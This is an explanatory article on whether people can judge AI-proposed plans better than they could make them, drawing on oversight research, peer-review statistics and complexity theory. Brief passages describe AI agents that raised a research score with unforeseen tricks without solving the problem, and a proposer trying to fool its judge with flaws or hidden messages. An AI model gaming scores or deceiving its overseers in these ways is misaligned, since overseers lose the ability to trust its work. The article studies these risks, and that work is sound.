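# Choosing among AI-proposed plans: is judging a plan easier than making one?

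## What does it mean to judge plans without making them?

Choosing among AI-proposed plans is a way of directing AI systems in which the systems devise plans and a person decides which one goes ahead. It is part of research on human oversight of AI, the study of how people can keep control of systems whose work they could not do themselves. If telling a good plan from a bad one is easier than thinking of a good one, people could direct AI systems towards results that no person would have known how to plan for. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike stated the general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. People use that slogan for several different claims, some much more plausible than others.

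### Two arrangements

In one arrangement, the person writes the plan. She breaks the job into short steps, gives each step to an AI system and looks at the result before moving on to the next. The systems may do every step faster and better than she could, but she chooses the steps and the idea behind them. If she has never thought of emptying a reservoir before a storm, no system working through her list will empty one. Her planning ability limits what the systems achieve, and that limit is the planning ceiling.

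In the other arrangement, an AI system works out several complete plans, and the person picks one or rejects them all. She still sets the goal and the budget, but she no longer works out how to reach the goal. Her judgment now limits the result, because she may pass over an excellent plan or choose a terrible one. Many real cases fall between the two arrangements, since someone who asks for revisions or combines two proposals is again doing part of the planning.

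Approval is a person's favourable rating of a plan or a step, given before anyone knows the outcome. People can use it to choose which plan goes ahead. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose using it to train the system that makes the plans.

### Five plans for one river

In this invented case, the water manager of a river city has to protect it against floods for the next thirty years. She asks an AI system for plans and gets five. The figures are the flood damage each plan prevents minus its cost, in millions of dollars.

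| Plan | Manager's estimate | Value it would turn out to have |
|---|---|---|
| Levee: raise the river wall by a metre | 20 | 30 |
| Basin: dig a storage basin upstream that fills at high water | 80 | 70 |
| Wetland: buy out the lowest streets and let them flood | 40 | 50 |
| Tunnel: bore a storm tunnel and pump the water out | 50 | −40 |
| Gates: empty two existing reservoirs whenever forecasters expect a storm | 60 | 90 |

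Nobody can see the right-hand column when the manager chooses, so she relies on her estimates and picks the basin. On her own, she would have written a plan for street barriers and wider drains, worth 55.

A plan is a proposed course of action, including its steps and intended outcome, that someone judges before anyone carries it out. The proposer is whoever draws up the plans, which here is the AI system but could also be a firm of engineers. The manager is the judge because she accepts, rejects or chooses among plans she did not make. The five plans in front of her are the menu.

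Generation means producing a plan that meets a given standard. If the city's standard is that the hospital stays dry when the river rises six metres, a proposer has to come up with a plan that keeps it dry. Evaluation means estimating how good a given plan is, possibly with error. The middle column of the table holds five evaluations, all off by at least 10. Verification is stricter, because it means establishing that a given plan meets a stated standard. The manager's estimate of 80 for the basin doesn't establish this, but an engineer who runs a six-metre flood through a sound model of the river and finds that the hospital stays dry has verified the basin against the city's standard.

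Checking a plan against a standard can reveal only the problems that the standard covers. The tunnel might well pass the engineer's test with its pumps running, but the pumps draw their power from a substation that floods first, and the test doesn't include the substation.

The generation-verification gap is the difference in difficulty between producing a plan of a given quality and telling that a plan has that quality. Judging accuracy is a separate concept and is one measure of how well a judge evaluates plans. It is the correlation between the values she assigns to plans and the values they turn out to have. She would score 1 if her estimates rose and fell in exact step with the true values, and 0 if they had no linear relation to them. The manager scores about 0.36. Without the tunnel she would score 0.8, so that one misjudgement accounts for most of her shortfall.

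### Three claims behind one slogan

"Evaluation is easier than generation" can mean that checking a plan takes less effort than making it. It can also mean that a person can recognise a good plan that she could not have made. Or it can mean that a person who examines a plan will catch every serious flaw in it.

The most familiar claim is that judging a plan takes less effort than making one. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the examples of a Sudoku, which takes much longer to solve than to check, and a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though any layperson can quickly find out whether it works. How easy the website is to check depends on the standard, since a layperson can tell that the photographs load but not whether the passwords are safe. Wei also lists tasks where checking takes about as much work as solving, such as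 adding two 900-digit numbers, and others where it takes more. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it does people good would take years. Preparation can make checking easier. Someone who writes a thorough set of tests for a programming exercise can then check any number of solutions at once. A good river model would help the water manager in the same way, because it would take a lot of work to build but little to use on each plan after that.

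Being able to check an answer with little effort does not show that a person can judge answers she could not have produced, since most people who check a Sudoku could have solved it. Judging a plan she could not have produced may also take a lot of effort. If the manager needed a year of modelling to satisfy herself that such a plan was good, she would still have recognised a good plan that would never have occurred to her.

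People can sometimes recognise what they could not make. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, mention Shakespeare, whose brilliance is plain to readers who could not write as he did. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports a similar result for a reward model (a model that scores answers) built on a small language model. The model learned to distinguish correct Hamiltonian cycles from incorrect ones accurately. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The same model could not produce a single correct cycle, even for the networks in its training set.

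But a flood plan has no simple test like the one for a route through a network. Judging can fail even in the board game Go, which has fixed rules. In the second game of its match against the champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move, the 37th, that top players took for a blunder. They were the best judges available and had only one move to assess, but they understood that it was brilliant only after the game. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that a human overseer could not have predicted how strong the move was. The manager makes a milder version of the same mistake when she ranks the gates second, although they are the best plan she has.

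The claim that a judge will catch every serious flaw is harder to defend, because a single miss refutes it. Leike's own example counts against it. He says people are not good at finding all the bugs in a program, which is why so much software has bugs, but he finds it much easier to decide whether something is really a bug once another AI system has pointed to it. This supports the claim about effort for flaws that someone else has already located, but it gives no reason to think that a person working alone will find them all. A manager who corrects four mistakes in the tunnel plan has done a lot of competent checking, but the tunnel will still fail if the manager overlooks the substation.

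### Three standards of success

How good a judge has to be depends on the standard she must meet. The lowest standard is that she choose a better plan than the one she would have written. A safety standard requires her to reject every disastrous plan, which for the city means any plan that leaves it worse off than building nothing. The highest standard is that she recognise the best plan proposed. The manager's choice of the basin beats her own plan by 15 and avoids disaster, but it falls short of the best plan by 20.

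If her own plan is the baseline, going "beyond her planning ability" means that the city gets more than 55. The city does gain, but her judging may have contributed little. If all five plans had been worth more than 55, she could have picked one at random and still beaten her own plan, and the gain would have come entirely from the proposer. In the table, a random pick is worth 40 on average, so her judging did contribute something.

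Under the safety standard, judging plans without making them means that the manager can approve plans she could not have devised, but never approves a ruinous one. A judge who rejects every plan meets this standard and achieves nothing, so it is useful only alongside one of the others. The manager met it partly by luck, because she estimated the tunnel to be the next best plan after the basin and the gates, and would have chosen it if those two had not been on the menu. Averages can hide this kind of failure. The basin gains 15 over her own plan and the tunnel loses 95, so a city that made seven choices like the basin and one like the tunnel would be 10 ahead in total and would still have built the tunnel. Of the three claims behind the slogan, only the claim that a judge catches every serious flaw would rule that out.

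If she can always recognise the best plan, her own ability to make plans no longer limits the result. The city gets the proposer's best plan, 90 in this case, and whenever the proposer's best plan improves, so does the city's result. For this she has to rank the good plans correctly among themselves, which is a different skill from rejecting the bad ones. Aaron Scher makes this point about research papers in *Note on something from the superalignment section*. He says that readers, himself included, tend to think of themselves as good critics when they rightly dismiss bad papers, but he doubts that separating bad papers from the rest is enough when the rest range from okay to great.

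An experiment on language models shows that a judge can improve on its own usual performance and still fall far short of perfect choice. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempt each of 100 command-line computing tasks 32 times, and then had several models pick the attempt most likely to have succeeded. A random pick, which reflects the small model's usual performance, succeeded 42% of the time, and a perfect judge would have reached 85%. The small model reached 54% when choosing among its own attempts, only 28% of the way from random to perfect choice. A much stronger model, GLM-5.2, reached 65% on the same attempts. On one task from a harder set, where only one of 32 attempts had worked, the small model rated 31 of them as successes. These judges could see finished attempts, including error messages. Someone judging a flood plan has no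 such record, so her task is probably harder.

### The gap as machine learning researchers measure it

In machine learning, "generation-verification gap" has a narrower sense, comparing a model's skill at checking answers with its skill at producing them. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap using a model that writes N answers to a prompt and selects the one it ranks highest. The model has a gap if, for some N, the selected answers are better on average than a single answer. Because the model wrote every answer itself, a gap shows that it can rank its own work, but not whether it could recognise work better than it can produce. An earlier definition, in *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), lets one model check another's answers, which is closer to the manager's position. In that paper's tests, the gap grew with the checker's ability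 and shrank as the producer became more able. If people follow the same pattern, a person judging plans from a better planner should expect her choice to add little. She may still end up with a better plan than her own, because the gap measures improvement over the proposer's average plan, which may already be better than hers.

The machine-learning gap can also vanish or reverse. Song and colleagues found no gap, or a negative one, in small models on mathematics problems under nearly every method of checking. When models trained repeatedly on answers they had selected themselves, the gap fell to zero within a few rounds. Davidson and colleagues taught models invented facts and found that the models could confirm a fact before they could state it, though the difference generally closed as training went on. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak,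 Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models checked and produced answers with nearly the same accuracy on exam questions and competition mathematics, and that the smaller models were worse at checking. They explain that producing can be easier when many answers are correct, because a producer can choose an easy one, while a checker has to judge whatever borderline case it is given. However, *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that on open-ended problems in advanced mathematics, models judged the steps of their own solutions correctly more often than they had written correct steps. A checker that passed every step would be right exactly as often as the steps were, so these models must have caught some of their own errors, though evidently not all of them.

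## Why would judging a plan be easier than making one?

Leike's own case for the principle rests mostly on everyday examples of people judging things they did not make. He set it out in December 2022, while working at OpenAI, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He hoped that AI systems would take over most alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend, and that people would spend their time judging the results. He described five domains in which he thinks judging is easier. He granted that these don't prove it is easier in alignment research, but he thought they were strong evidence that it is.

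### Leike's five domains

Leike begins with formal problems. Most computer scientists believe that for a large class of these, finding a solution is harder than checking one, and Leike adds that the algorithms found so far fit this belief. A proof in a formal language is the clearest example, since a program can check every step mechanically, however long it took to find the proof.

For games, he argues that nobody would watch a sport if they couldn't tell who was winning and who was playing well, and that competitions would be dull if playing well were easy. A spectator can compare the players' armies in the strategy game StarCraft, or read the scoreboard at a football match. This is partly a selection effect, because games that outsiders can't follow don't draw crowds, so popular sports are a poor sample of human activities. Spectators also judge positions that the players have already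 reached, whereas judging a plan is more like predicting whether a move will win before the opponent has answered it. Experts watching AlphaGo got that kind of prediction wrong.

Comparing two smartphones is much easier than building a better one, and Leike thinks this holds even for vague qualities such as how nice a phone is to hold. He gives nutritional supplements as a counterexample. Buyers would need laboratory equipment to check whether the pills contain what the label claims. Without it, they can only take the pills and see how they feel, and poor products often flood the market.

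His argument about jobs is economic. An employer can spend only a small fraction of an employee's working hours evaluating her work. If that weren't enough time to tell good work from bad, promotions and dismissals would be close to random, and companies that skipped them would outcompete those that didn't. At most, this shows that employers do better than chance when they have months of finished work to go by.

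Academic research is the domain closest to the work he wants AI systems to do, and he admits that it is notoriously hard to judge. Non-experts typically decide which projects get public money, and a lot of weak work gets funded. He still thinks judging research is easier than doing it, and his evidence comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

Leike also names tasks where the principle fails. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than finding out whether a scrambled file contains one. When he repeated the case in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, an audience member pointed out that digital signatures work the other way round, because nobody can produce one without the secret key but anyone can check it. In the same talk Leike said he didn't know whether people have any good system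 for telling which economic policies are good, and an economic policy is much more like a flood plan than a smartphone is.

Leike leaves open how much easier judging is without feedback from the real world, a question that matters a great deal for plans. He gives the example of code that the judge dare not run because it may do damage. She has to find any hidden flaw by reading, and Leike thinks it could then be easier to rewrite the code from scratch. Most of his everyday examples include feedback, since the shopper holds the phone and the employer sees the work. The water manager has to choose before anyone has dug or built anything, and her river model replaces only part of the missing feedback.

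Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to do, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to solve it again. That may go too far, since a check that took as much work as the original research could still convince people, though slowly. The argument also shows only how bad things would be if judging were no easier, which is not evidence that it is easier.

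### How much do reviewing committees agree?

Leike estimates that writing a NeurIPS paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviewers spend a total of about 12 hours judging it. Yet two committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, which he calls incredibly high for so little effort. The figure comes from an experiment that Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. As chairs of the 2021 conference, they picked a tenth of the submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees, without telling either committee. Of the 882 papers that remained when the first reviews went out, the committees disagreed on 203, or 23%.

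Much of the agreement would have arisen by chance, because the conference rejects most papers. The committees accepted 22.7% on average. Two committees that each accepted this share at random would both accept 5.2% of the papers (0.227 squared) and both reject 59.8% (0.773 squared), so they would agree on about 65%. The real committees' agreement rate was 12 percentage points higher, out of a possible 35.

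| Decision | Share of papers chosen | Agreement | Agreement by chance | Part of the way from chance to perfect agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014: accept or reject | 25% | 74.1% | 62.5% | 31% |
| 2021: accept or reject | 22.7% | 77.0% | 64.9% | 35% |
| 2021: highlight or not | 3.1% | 94.6% | 94.1% | 8% |

Even the 2021 figure slightly overstates agreement, because it includes 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews, and all of these count as agreements. Without them, the committees agreed on 73% of papers, compared with the 61% expected by chance. That is 31% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, the same as in 2014.

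Leike also says that committees agree 94% of the time about which papers deserve an oral presentation or a "spotlight", the honours NeurIPS gives to a few accepted papers. They agree that often because neither committee honoured the great majority of papers, so the figure is almost no evidence that they agree on which papers are best. One committee chose 29 papers and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. The second committee rejected 13 of the first committee's 29.

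Leike compares these rates with the 70–80% agreement among the people who rate answers for OpenAI. If those raters choose between two answers, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so 75% agreement is halfway between chance and perfect agreement. By that measure, they agree more than the committees do.

The committees' decisions were still informative. A paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that one committee turned down. Reviewing provided this useful information for about a hundredth of the effort of writing the paper, which supports the claim that judging takes less effort than making. But the 49% figure also means that a second run of the same process would replace about half of the accepted papers.

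Agreement between committees doesn't show that they chose well, though. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 conference and ran the first version of the experiment, point out in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that two committees that chose papers by counting each paper's references would agree perfectly and choose badly. After correcting for how generous each reviewer generally was, Cortes and Lawrence split the scores into a part that all reviewers of a paper shared and a part specific to each reviewer. The two parts were about equally large.

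In the 2021 experiment, the two committees' average scores for a paper had a correlation of 0.586. If the scores were correlated only because both reflected the paper's real quality, each committee's judging accuracy would be the square root of 0.586, about 0.77. Any shared bias, such as a taste for fashionable topics, would also raise the correlation, and their accuracy would then be lower than 0.77.

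Cortes and Lawrence compared the reviewers' scores with the citations papers had received seven years after the 2014 conference. Among accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones. Citations are a rough measure of quality, and accepted papers cover a narrow range of scores, which weakens any correlation. Still, the pattern fits Scher's suspicion that dismissing bad work is a different skill from ranking good work. A manager with the reviewers' skills would be better at rejecting the tunnel than at choosing between the basin and the gates.

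Reviewers also missed serious flaws. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that one committee accepted four papers, one of them as a spotlight, that the conference finally rejected for what it considered a fatal flaw. The two sets of committees flagged 23 and 22 papers for ethical concerns, with only three in common. Writing the papers didn't make people good judges of them either. Authors typically put their chance of acceptance at about 70%, but the actual rate was about 26%, and co-authors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better.

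### What Leike has said since

Leike, who now works at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that he was more optimistic about alignment than ever. But he reported little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no crisp measure of success, although his team had concentrated its oversight research on them for much of 2025. One such task is applying research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, and he worries that people don't know how to evaluate it reliably. He suggests letting AI systems try many ideas, including poor ones, and filtering the findings afterwards. He also warns that many current methods won't work in the same way once people can no longer read and understand what models produce, as they still can today.

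Three months later he and four co-authors published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al.), a direct test of AI systems as research planners. They gave nine AI agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and scored each method by the share of the performance gap between the two models that it closed. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of adjusting known methods, while the agents reached 0.97 after five days. The researchers say that understanding and verifying the agents' ideas took them far less time than proposing such ideas themselves would have.

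This is better evidence for Leike's principle than the NeurIPS figures, because it concerns ideas that AI systems had proposed and people had not thought of. But the researchers could see each idea's score. Before the results came in, they judged much less accurately, and the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. The score was also misleading at times. Some agents raised it without solving the problem, using tricks that none of the researchers had predicted, and one of the best ideas brought no clear improvement when the researchers tried it in Anthropic's production training. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, concludes that the bottleneck in alignment research could shift from proposing ideas to evaluating them.

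### Does a judge have to catch every fault?

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, holds a stronger version of Leike's principle. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, he wrote that in research and development verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He gave little argument for this there, but elsewhere he has given three reasons. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one. Investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. And he can tell that a piece of software is useful to him more easily than he can write it.

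John Wentworth, who disagrees with Christiano, replied that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. He expects that almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper if missing an error carried the death penalty. Christiano answered that nobody would then be competent to write one either, and that delegating work never required such a standard. He thinks it is enough, for both fraud and AI systems, that faults have a meaningful chance of being discovered. A judge can also refuse anything she can't assess. If she asks for a pile of sand more than six inches high and can't tell whether the one she gets is tall enough, she can ask for a taller one.

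Whether a meaningful chance of catching a fault is enough depends on how much harm a missed fault would do. Suppose that one in twenty of the plans a city receives is ruinous, and that the manager catches four out of five of those. Then one plan in every hundred is ruinous and goes unnoticed. A city could accept that rate when choosing playground equipment, since it could replace whatever failed, but it might not get a second try at flood defences. The fraud example is also limited, because people know how much work it took to catch the frauds that were discovered but know nothing about the ones no one has noticed. Asking for a clearer plan helps only when the judge knows that she is unsure. The manager never thought about the tunnel's power supply, so she was not unsure about it.

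### Faults that buyers do not notice

Wentworth's main argument is about faults that people overlook when they choose. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he looks around his house at his keyboard, desk, carpet and flip-flops. He expects that if he studied any of these closely, he would usually find a fault that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to fix. He didn't notice the fault when he bought the item, so it didn't affect his choice, and the maker had no reason to spend money on removing it. On this view, consumer products are evidence that judging is hard, because competition improves only the qualities that buyers notice. Wentworth expects the same problem when people delegate alignment research to AI systems. They won't know what to pay attention to, and the work will be bad in ways they overlook. He doesn't rule out that delegating could work anyway.

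Readers objected that a buyer doesn't need a perfect product. One wrote that when he learns more about a popular product, he mostly discovers clever features he would never have thought of. This is a fair reply if the standard is doing better than one could alone. Wentworth's keyboard may have an annoying fault, but it is certainly better than any he could have built. His argument applies to the other two standards, recognising the best option and rejecting every disastrous one, since a buyer who doesn't know what to look for can fail at both. He concedes that his claim is hard to test, because it is a weak claim about a great many things and someone would have to study many of them in depth.

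### The air-conditioner test

Wentworth and Christiano had already argued in detail about one product, the portable air conditioner, which cools a room by blowing hot air out through a hose in the window. A one-hose unit takes this air from the room, so warm air leaks in from outside to replace it and undoes some of the cooling. A two-hose unit draws the air from outside instead. Wentworth thought one-hose units were absurdly inefficient and sold only because buyers didn't understand the problem.

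Christiano estimated the share of the cooling that a one-hose unit loses as

(outside temperature − inside temperature) ÷ (exhaust temperature − inside temperature).

With 90°F outside, 80°F inside and exhaust air at 120°F, the loss is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. Christiano expected a loss of 25–30% in such conditions, which meant a second hose would increase the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature by 33–43%. Wentworth expected an increase of at least 50%, and most likely around 100%. Wentworth announced the test in April 2022 in *Preregistration*, under his screen name, johnswentworth (2022), and Christiano restated his own prediction in the comments.

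Wentworth taped a cardboard second hose to his own one-hose unit and hung thermometers around the room. As he reported in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*, the second hose increased the temperature difference by 10% with the fan on low (from 20.6°F to 22.7°F) and by 19% on high (from 18.7°F to 22.2°F), far less than either man had predicted.

Most of the temperature difference they had chosen to measure was not caused by the air conditioner. With the unit off, the room was still 13.1°F cooler than the air outside, probably because the neighbouring rooms kept it cool or because it warmed up very slowly. Wentworth then recalculated, using the room's temperature with the unit off as the baseline, and found that with the fan on high, one hose cooled the room by 2.6°F and two hoses by 5.1°F, about twice as much. Christiano's formula also gave much larger gains, of 75% to 180%, once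 Wentworth put in the measured temperatures, because the exhaust air was cooler than Christiano had guessed.

Wentworth warned readers to be suspicious of this second analysis because he chose it after seeing the data. The result also depends on the baseline, which he measured with the unit off in the evening, when it was 82°F outside. He ran the other tests at 85–88°F. If the room with the unit off would have been two degrees warmer in the afternoon heat, the same readings would give cooling of 4.6°F and 7.1°F, a gain of 54% instead of a doubling.

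Neither analysis tests what buyers notice. Wentworth argued that a $20 hose is obviously worth adding to a $300–500 air conditioner, so buyers must be missing something. A critic replied that the one-hose unit had cooled the room to a comfortable temperature, that shops also sell two-hose units, and that Wentworth had ignored manufacturers' constraints on packing and price. Christiano had pointed out that the official cooling ratings already put one-hose units about 15% lower, though he agreed that the ratings still overstated their performance. Settling the matter would require explaining the difference to a group of shoppers and seeing whether they changed their minds. Testing one machine in one room can show roughly what a second hose does, but not how often people buy things with faults they don't see. The test does show that two careful people who had studied the question could both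 misjudge its result, because the room stayed much cooler than the air outside even with the machine off.

### Which claim does each example support?

These examples support different claims, and "easy to judge" doesn't describe a single kind of task. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. A laboratory could test whether a supplement contains what its label claims, so the obstacle is the cost of testing. In Wentworth's account of the air conditioner, the buyer doesn't know there is anything to check.

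| Example | Judging takes less effort than making | People recognise what they could not make | The judge catches every serious flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof with a checking program | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the proof itself |
| Spectator sports | Yes | Yes, once play is under way | No |
| Smartphones and useful software | Yes | Yes, after trying them | No |
| Supplements | Not without a laboratory | No | No |
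| Employees | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| NeurIPS papers | Yes | Little evidence, since most reviewers write such papers themselves | No, some accepted papers had fatal flaws |
| Fraud | Often | Not relevant | No |
| Research ideas from AI agents | Yes | Yes, with scores to go by | No, the agents' tricks surprised everyone |
| Portable air conditioners | Yes | Yes, if cooling the room is enough | No, on Wentworth's account |

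Only the formal proof supports the claim that a judge can catch every serious flaw, because someone has written down exactly what counts as a correct step and a program can check every step. The program still can't check whether the theorem is the one people needed.

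## What does complexity theory show about finding and checking plans?

Leike's first example, formal problems, comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Complexity theorists have defined exactly what it means for an answer to be easier to check than to find. Some have also studied planning and found that, for certain kinds of plan, checking is as hard as finding, or harder.

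### P and NP

Complexity theorists mostly study yes-or-no problems, such as whether a network has a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every point once. They measure how fast the number of steps a program needs grows with the size of the problem. A program runs in polynomial time, which theorists count as fast, if that number grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as the square or the cube. For a problem of size 60, a program that takes the cube of the size needs 216,000 steps, while one whose steps double with every unit of size needs more than a billion billion.

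P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. For the network, the proof is the round trip. A network of 20 points can have up to 61 million billion round trips, but checking one takes only 20 look-ups, one for each leg.

A "no" may not have a short proof, because there is no such round trip to point to. Problems in which every "no" has a short proof form a class called co-NP. For example, if some storm would flood the hospital under the manager's plan, an engineer can prove it by describing the storm, but there may be no short proof that the hospital would stay dry in every possible storm. This is a formal version of Leike's remark that a bug is easier to confirm than to find.

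A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. NP-complete problems are therefore the hardest in NP. The round-trip problem is NP-complete, and so is satisfiability, the problem of whether some setting of yes-or-no variables makes a given logical formula true. Other classes have complete problems in the same sense.

If P and NP were the same class, every problem whose answers are quick to check would also be quick to solve. Most computer scientists believe the classes differ. Bill Gasarch has polled people on the question three times since 2002, and *our thoughts on pnp* (2020) puts the share who believe the classes differ at 80%, with a higher share among those who have worked on the question more.

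Nobody has published an accepted proof, but AI systems have recently proved a related result. On 23 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that VP differs from VNP. These classes are the counterparts of P and NP for calculations with polynomials. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the result does not by itself separate P from NP, but quotes the theorist Scott Aaronson as feeling for the first time that a proof separating them might not be far off. *Another AI Breakthrough*, a newsletter post that relies on an AI system's explanation, describes a claim that points the opposite way, a method for one type of satisfiability problem that would be much faster than theorists thought possible. Experts had not finished reviewing the method, and it would not settle whether P equals NP either.

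The VP and VNP proofs also show how little work checking can take. Both companies wrote their proofs in the formal language Lean, and three independent programs checked and accepted Anthropic's proof. RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reported that Anthropic acknowledged no human mathematician had yet checked it.

### Wentworth's objection

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth points out that NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P and NP differ, some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. But that result would give no reason to think solutions are easy to check for a problem outside NP, such as choosing a flood plan.

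His counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that halts, meaning it eventually finishes instead of running for ever. Writing one is easy, since a program that prints one word and stops will do. But Alan Turing proved that no method, however slow, can tell for every program a judge might receive whether it halts.

Several readers thought it unfair to compare one easy case of producing with every possible case of checking. The program that prints one word is as easy to check as to write. One reader suggested a better example, a number that is the product of exactly two primes. Anyone can make one by multiplying, say, 83 by 89 to get 7,387. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, a judge who receives only the product would have to factor it, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. But if the proposer also hands over the two primes, the judge can quickly multiply them and test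 that each is prime.

Another reader turned this into a general argument. P and NP are classes of questions, and the theory doesn't tie a question to one method of proof. Suppose a proposer has a program that searches for a proof that the answer is "yes" and finds one whenever it exists. The judge can ignore the proposer's proof, run the same program herself, and accept the claim if it finds a proof. Her check then takes no longer than the proposer's search. So if the judge may use any valid method, checking a claim is never harder than finding a proof of it. If P and NP differ, as is believed, checking is sometimes far easier.

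This argument is correct, but it helps a judge of plans less than it seems to. A proposer can have a good plan without having a proof that it is good. For example, an AI system might suggest emptying the reservoirs because similar schemes worked elsewhere, which isn't a proof. The argument also assumes the judge can run the proposer's search, which a person judging the plans of a more capable system can't do.

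Christiano's answer was that the judge can refuse unclear cases, as with his pile of sand. Suppose she asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in the rules of arithmetic and stops when it finds one. She can send it back and ask for a simpler program without settling whether arithmetic is consistent. Similarly, one reader noted that it is hard to tell whether a piece of HTML, the code that web pages are written in, is harmless, so most sites make users write in a simpler notation.

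A judge who strictly refused unclear cases would have turned down AlphaGo's 37th move. Wentworth instead objected that refusal helps only with cases that look unclear. If the proposer is trying to fool the judge, it will look for a program that clearly seems to halt but doesn't. Christiano expected that somebody could then explain the trick to the judge, and he asked for examples of flaws that stay hard to recognise even after an explanation. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples, so it means little that they haven't seen any. Christiano answered that people can look for them in software, where an attack eventually shows who was right. He had looked at some results from a contest for programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

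Readers disagree less about single flaws than about what follows from being able to confirm them. A specific flaw is a short proof that a plan is bad. One reader asked how a judge who finds and fixes one flaw after another would ever know that none remained. Another gave the example of a plan that might contain a dangerous hidden message. Even if it contains none, that is hard to establish by reading the plan.

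### A sand castle in three steps

Wentworth's examples concern programs and numbers. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, compared finding plans with checking them when actions have uncertain effects. In their example, someone who wants a sand castle can dig or build. Digging produces a moat half the time. Building produces a castle with probability 1/2 if there is a moat to hold back the waves, and 1/4 if there isn't. A finished castle stays up, but a failed attempt to build one destroys any moat half the time.

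One of their plans is to dig twice and then build. After two digs there is a moat with probability 3/4, so the probability of success is

(3/4 × 1/2) + (1/4 × 1/4) = 0.4375.

A person could also skip the moat and try to build three times. That plan fails only if all three attempts fail, so the probability of success is

1 − (3/4)³ = 0.578.

The same rules give the probability for each of the eight possible plans with three steps.

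| Plan | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| Build, build, build | 0.578 |
| Dig, build, build | 0.563 |
| Build, dig, build | 0.531 |
| Dig, dig, build | 0.438 |
| Build, build, dig | 0.438 |
| Dig, build, dig | 0.375 |
| Build, dig, dig | 0.250 |
| Dig, dig, dig | 0 |

A moat doubles the chance that an attempt to build succeeds, but every dig uses up a step in which the person could have tried to build. The descriptions of the plans don't show which effect is larger. Littman and colleagues also describe a more careful plan, which is to dig up to three times, stopping as soon as there is a moat, and then build once. It succeeds with probability 0.469, still well below three plain attempts. A judge who chose the plan that seemed best thought out would probably choose badly here, even though she knew all the rules and could read every plan in a few seconds.

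### When chance decides the outcome

The sand-castle calculation is short because the beach has only two yes-or-no facts, whether there is a moat and whether there is a castle, which give four possible states. A river model with 40 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a particular pump works or a particular gate is open, has more than a trillion states. Littman and colleagues distinguish flat descriptions of a domain (the setting in which a plan operates), which list every state, from compact descriptions, which list the facts and how each action changes them. A compact description can therefore be short even when the number of states is enormous.

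They compare two problems. In one, a judge has to decide whether a given plan's probability of success is above a given standard. They call this plan evaluation, but it is a form of verification because the answer has to be exactly right. In the other, a planner has to decide whether at least one plan of limited size meets the standard. The limit is roughly the length of the domain's description, so that plans are short enough to write down.

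Chance makes plans harder both to find and to check. For example, suppose the city stays dry exactly when a logical formula with 40 yes-or-no variables is true.

- If the planner controls all 40 variables, she needs just one setting that makes the formula true. This is satisfiability, which is NP-complete.
- If chance sets all 40 with fair coins, the question is whether the city stays dry in more than half of about a trillion cases. This is a complete problem for the class PP, whose problems come down to whether more than half of a huge number of cases pass a quick test.
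- If the planner controls ten and chance sets the other 30, she needs a setting of her ten that keeps the city dry in more than half of the billion or so cases that remain. This is a complete problem for NP^PP, the class of problems that someone could solve by guessing an answer and checking it with a machine that solved PP problems instantly.

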